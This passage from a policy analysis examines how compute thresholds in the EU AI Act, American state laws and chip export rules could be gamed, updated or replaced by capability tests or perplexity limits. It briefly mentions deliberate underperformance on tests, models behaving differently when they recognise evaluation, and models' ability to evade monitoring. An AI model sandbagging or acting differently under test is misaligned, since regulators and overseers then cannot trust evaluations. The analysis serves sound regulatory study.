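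Renting from several data centres could get around the limit, so the rule adds together sites networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster has already advised companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would combine them, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. It is too early to know whether any have done so.

### Models near the compute thresholds

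Some chips have been designed to the limits. The H20 used 98.7 percent of the TPP available below the notification tier, and the RTX 4090 D used about 98 percent of its limit. If AI developers behaved the same way, models would cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, with few just above. No published study seems to have tested for this, and the available data show no clear cluster.

A test would first need an estimate of how many models to expect near the line without the law, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a basis for one. In data from 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, enough to train about the same number of them. By that pattern, about as many models should fall between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations as between 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, because the upper end of each range is 1.43 times the lower end.

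At the 2024 pace, about 24 new models a year would exceed 10^25 operations. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to the largest known run, about 5 × 10^26, about 9 percent, or two a year, would fall in the range just above the threshold. Chance alone would leave that range empty in about one year out of nine. Even perfect data for a single year could therefore reveal a cluster only if it were very large.

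In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 55 models as above or possibly above 10^25 operations. For 46 of them, the estimates are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold a close case falls on. The other nine estimates are also inexact. According to Epoch AI's documentation for its wider database, even the most confident estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, while the ranges in this test span a factor of only 1.43.

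Epoch AI's estimates also leave out some of the computation that European law counts. They include pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. If a developer used 8.5 × 10^24 operations for training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, its model would exceed the threshold by the European Commission's count but not by Epoch AI's.

For some open models, the developers publish enough information to apply the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token. The table uses the number of parameters active for each token and covers only pre-training.

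| Model | Released | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 | 18 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

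Qwen2.5-72B comes closest to the European threshold from below, but an ordinary explanation is that its developer, Alibaba, had released a model of the same size in 2023 and trained the new one on more data. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B alongside a model with nearly four times the threshold's compute, so it was almost certainly not trying to avoid the law. All six models appeared before the European duties began to apply in August 2025, so they mainly show what developers did under little legal pressure.

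Even less evidence is available near the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reported that in April 2025 only two publicly available models had used more than that, compared with about 30 above 10^25. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. If it used about a fifth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, as Epoch AI's comparison suggests, its total was about equal to the threshold.

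OpenAI's shift towards post-training is a more likely reason for GPT-5's smaller compute total than an attempt to stay under the threshold, though the model would look suspicious in a chart of models around that threshold. When GPT-5 came out, California's governor had not yet signed SB 53, and President Trump had already revoked the federal order that used the same threshold.

### What developers disclose

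In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's training compute, size and hardware, citing competition and safety. The European threshold was not yet law, so this secrecy did not begin as a way to avoid it.

Meta, by contrast, published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Inflection, a smaller American company, said in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 floating-point operations. That figure is too rounded to tell whether the model exceeded the threshold the EU was then negotiating, but a company trying to look small would probably not have advertised it.

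Other statements only compare a model with earlier ones or place it above or below a threshold. xAI said it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. The business professor Ethan Mollick reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This places the model below the American threshold but does not show whether it was close.

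The statements contain no evidence that a company reduced a training run to avoid a law, but a developer that did this would have little reason to announce it. Ansari points out that thresholds rely on figures the developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way of checking them.

The European Commission can learn more than outsiders because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training and give those records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission could use them to look for models just below the threshold and ask whether the developers had changed their plans, though it would still have only a small number of models to study.

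### Why a sales ban is a stronger motive

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped the sales. Without a chip below the limits, the company would have lost nearly all of that revenue. A developer whose model is above a compute threshold can still sell it and loses only the cost of the duties, which was $15 million per model in the earlier invented example. Nvidia's H20 sales in that quarter were about 300 times as much, though not all of that was profit.

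Like the silver dealer, Nvidia gained on every sale, so it could spread the cost of one redesign over hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer that shrinks a model gains only once, and the smaller model may appeal less to every customer.

Part of the difference is whether notifying a government lets it block the product. Nvidia designed the H20 and the RTX 4090 D to avoid even the notification procedure, which threatened the same revenue as a ban because it let the American government block the sale. A developer that notifies the European Commission does not need permission to release its model. If a compute threshold ever triggered a requirement for approval before release, developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below it.

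One explanation for the lack of a visible cluster is that the duties cost little compared with training a leading model. This is convincing for the largest companies, because they spend billions of dollars a year on computing and several had published their own safety frameworks before the laws required anything similar. It is less convincing for a newcomer near 10^25 operations. At the earlier estimate of $14 million for a run of that size, the duties could cost as much as the computing.

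The largest companies also have a competitive reason to ignore the thresholds. A company that stopped at 10^25 operations would have to compete with rivals that use up to 50 times as much compute. It might match an older capability as efficiency improves, but it could not expect to stay at the frontier.

Smaller developers may not have needed to adjust anything. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the compute that the European threshold allows, and Qwen3-235B used half. In both models, only a small part of the model processes each token, which saves computation, and Chinese developers have had limited access to the best chips. A developer trying to get the most from the threshold would have used the rest of the allowance, as Nvidia did with the H20.

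The short time since enforcement began is a weaker explanation than it appears. The EU agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, so developers have had three years to plan around it. They could also act late, since ending a training run early is much easier than redesigning a chip. But no regulator could fine them until the Commission gained its enforcement powers four months ago, in August 2026, and models planned since then may not be on the market yet. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force.

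Unlike the other explanations, secrecy could hide an existing cluster of models just below a threshold. It is the main reason to treat the lack of a visible cluster as weak evidence. Developers might also respond in ways that an analysis of training compute would miss. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the rules could make releasing a covered model less attractive. A developer could avoid the European duties by keeping such a model out of Europe, without reducing its training compute.

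## How thresholds are updated and backed up

The Latin Monetary Union could stop the dealers only by closing its mints. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission correct the treatment of individual models and requires it to amend the 10^25 threshold when technology makes it outdated.

### Correcting individual cases

The right to contest the presumption mainly helps companies whose training was inefficient and produced a weaker model than the total compute suggests. Because they can contest it, these companies have less reason to rearrange their training to get under the threshold.

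Under Article 51, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to catch. The criteria include benchmark results and the model's reach. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

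Designation is a suitable response to arbitrage in the strict sense. If a developer rearranges a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations to count as 10^25 and the model's capability stays the same, that capability would still justify designating the model.

The Commission now has strong powers to investigate such a case. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, it can demand access to a model's source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now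 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission is shorter of staff than of legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. If about 70 models now exceed 10^25 operations, as the 2024 pace of releases implies, that is roughly one person for every two models, not counting the work of finding models below the threshold.

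### The duty to amend the threshold

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would do so by delegated act, which changes details of an EU law under powers that the law gives the Commission. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A delegated act adopted in December 2026 would therefore take effect between March and June 2027.

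The Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold or designated a model below it by early December 2026. The official text still gave 10^25 in late July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones up to August 2028, none of which is a change to the threshold. The timeline is weaker evidence about designations, which it would not necessarily include.

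An internal Commission note from early February listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reporting by the regulatory news service MLex. The note also "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether that meant postponing it beyond 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's MLex report *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) said that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

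### Raising or lowering the line

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study was external advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

No fixed compute threshold will cover 10 to 20 models for long. In April 2025, only two publicly available models exceeded the higher threshold of 10^26 operations, but Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

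Erben and colleagues therefore suggested tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at one tenth of that run. Based on xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The method needs no forecast, but a company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a very large run, or hold it down by not disclosing one. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal duties.

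They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year. Training compute for leading models roughly doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for growth until the next one. Developers who know the review dates could time their projects around them. Erben and colleagues leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Such a body could respond faster and build its own expertise, but it would need more staff and leave developers less certain about the rules.

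If the law aims to cover every model with a given capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it brings many more models under the law, so limited regulatory capacity is a reason to raise it. Society may also learn to manage a capability that was once dangerous, which would be another reason to stop covering older models.

The table starts from a threshold of 10^25 operations and shows where the threshold would have to move under each aim. It assumes the largest runs grow fivefold a year and gives two rates of algorithmic progress.

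| Years after the starting point | Keep pace with the largest runs | Keep covering the same capability, 3-fold progress a year | Keep covering the same capability, 10-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After two years, the thresholds needed for the two aims differ by a factor of 225 to 2,500. At the faster rate of progress, the threshold would have fallen to 10^23, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

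The AI Act's wording favours a threshold that keeps pace with the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues also would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and prefer to use other rules for capabilities that have spread. This is reasonable for a law about frontier models, but someone then has to write those other rules. Raising the threshold to 10^26 today would release most of the models now above 10^25 from the heavier duties, whether or not their capabilities had become harmless.

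Erben and colleagues also describe a case in which neither raising nor lowering the threshold works. If developers keep an old base model and improve it through post-training that uses little compute, capability rises while total compute hardly changes. A threshold low enough to catch the improved models would also cover many others. In 2025, Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the gains from reinforcement learning, and GPT-5's strong results with less compute than GPT-4.5, now make that judgement look less secure.

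### Reviews in the American states

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Its recommendations are advisory, and only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

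New York and Illinois also wrote the 10^26 threshold into their statutory definitions, so changing it would ordinarily take another act. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written before any of the three laws, argued that a compute threshold needs an updating mechanism. As far as their definitions show, none of the states has a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models below the threshold, so a slow update is a bigger problem there than in Europe.

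### Capability tests

A law could rely on tests of what a model can do instead of using compute as a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices work through a simulation of the steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers already specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards.

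Such a test would remove the arbitrage between types of computation, because a model would get the same result whether its ability came from pre-training, distillation or reinforcement learning. But nobody can run the test before the model exists, and a developer that wants to avoid legal duties has a reason to make the model do badly on it.

How easy that would be depends on the test. *How to game the METR plot* examines a well-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human would need. In 2025 the leading models scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company could train for those topics to raise its score, or leave them out of training to lower it if a law imposed duties on models with high scores. Models may also behave differently when they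 recognise a test.

Tests also go out of date. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes models reaching the top of tests such as GPQA within about a year. A scale that combines many tests lasts longer because researchers can add harder ones. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, models would reach a legal limit set one unit above the current best model in about 20 months.

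### Rules based on the company

A law could also apply to a company as a whole, for instance once its total spending on AI computing passed a set amount. Failed experiments, teacher models and synthetic data would all count toward that total, so a company could not stay under the threshold by shifting work between them. Revenue tests, which California and New York already use, have the same advantage.

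Developers can avoid a company-based rule by moving work outside the company. They could buy a teacher model's answers from a separate business, or move a project into a new firm that an investor supplies with chips. Rules on affiliates cover firms under common ownership but not all firms linked by contract. A company-based rule also misses a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and as algorithms improve, this omission comes to outweigh the savings in paperwork.

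### Counts with adjustable weights

Regulators could keep counting operations but give each type a weight and revise the weights regularly, as the Basel Committee did with bank assets. Counting all operations equally undervalues reinforcement learning, for example, if each operation adds more capability there than in pre-training.

Suppose a regulator counts each reinforcement-learning operation as five. A project with 6 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning then counts as 1.1 × 10^25, although the developer performs only 7 × 10^24. Now suppose the weight is out of date, and two pre-training operations add as much capability as one reinforcement-learning operation. The developer replaces 4 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning with 8 × 10^23 of pre-training. It performs more computation for the same capability, but its legal total falls to 9.8 × 10^24.

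Any error in the weights therefore creates an opportunity similar to the silver trade. To set them correctly, the regulator would need to know how well the inputs replace each other, which developers themselves learn only from expensive experiments. Revising a weight would at least be easier than revising the mint ratio. If France had cut the legal value of silver to match the market, everybody holding five-franc pieces would have lost money. Nobody holds a stock of past operations that a new weight would devalue, although companies would certainly lobby over the weights.

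### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The proposal is for voluntary limits on development, but a law could use the same measure.

Researchers usually work with its logarithm, also called pre-training loss:

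log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p1 to pn are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

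Perplexity has an important advantage over a count of operations because it stays the same when a better algorithm makes the same prediction with half as many operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

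A model's loss does not reflect the capability added by reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a simpler comparison. GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

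Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the number by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but subtler changes, such as training for a goal other than predicting the next token, might leave doubt about whether the developer was gaming the measure.

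His third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 195. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.9 per token, the second has 0.6, although neither predicts the passage better. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would fix this.

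Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave uncontrolled by comparing reasoning models whose parameters are public. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

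Kaplan's objection that developers could game perplexity seems decisive against using it as the only test in a law. To lower a compute count honestly, a developer has to do fewer operations or find a substitute, which usually means giving something up, but it may be able to worsen a perplexity score without giving up anything. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would have much less room to game the results if it had to stay below several such measures at once.

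### Checking reported compute

A compute threshold also depends on honest reports. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers submit two estimates of compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's size and training data. A large gap between them would justify an investigation. They would also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, though a good result might come from a better algorithm or a strong teacher model.

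An inspector with access to the finished model can tell its size from the parameters, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so the inspector also needs training records. On clusters of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes separate logs for each chip unwieldy. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster instead.

Cloud companies could provide an independent check, because they know which customers used how many chips and for how long. Suppose a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days and reported 9 × 10^24 operations. The chips could have performed 2.56 × 10^25 operations at full speed. The report is accurate if utilisation was 35 percent, but at 40 percent the true total was 1.03 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The cloud company could use its records to detect a developer that had hidden most of a training run, but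 it could not settle a case this close to the threshold without good data on utilisation.

Unreported training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that the AI Act authorizes regulators to demand cloud companies' data, and many clusters are outside Europe.

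Some developers may accept outside checks voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and describes its plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such checks could reveal computation that a report on one model leaves out, but only at developers that agree to take part.

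### Speed and predictability

The monetary union agreed on quotas within about 13 months of the start of the silver rush, although a full suspension took until 1878. The EU has not changed its threshold in three years. At four- to fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown 64- to 125-fold in that time, far more than the tenfold increase in the threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed.

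The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because no evidence has emerged that developers are keeping their training compute just below the threshold. The French government could see silver arriving at the mint and knew which way to act. The Commission must decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, using compute figures that companies mostly keep private. American officials had public chip specifications and still took 17 months to restrict Nvidia's H20.

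Technical change may also be getting faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.02, the width of the range Pachocki singled out, would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which is less than the minimum period for objections to a delegated act.

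But changing the rules every seven weeks would be unworkable, because a large training run lasts two to six months and a developer needs to know before it starts which duties will apply. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds so that companies can plan, and having an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

An increase in the threshold could take effect at once, because a developer that planned to meet the duties loses little if the threshold rises during its training run. A decrease needs more notice because it could affect a company halfway through a run designed to stay below the old threshold. Six months would cover most runs already under way. The Commission could use designation for urgent cases during those months, but developers could predict its decisions more easily if it finished the work on systemic-risk criteria that it set aside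 in February.
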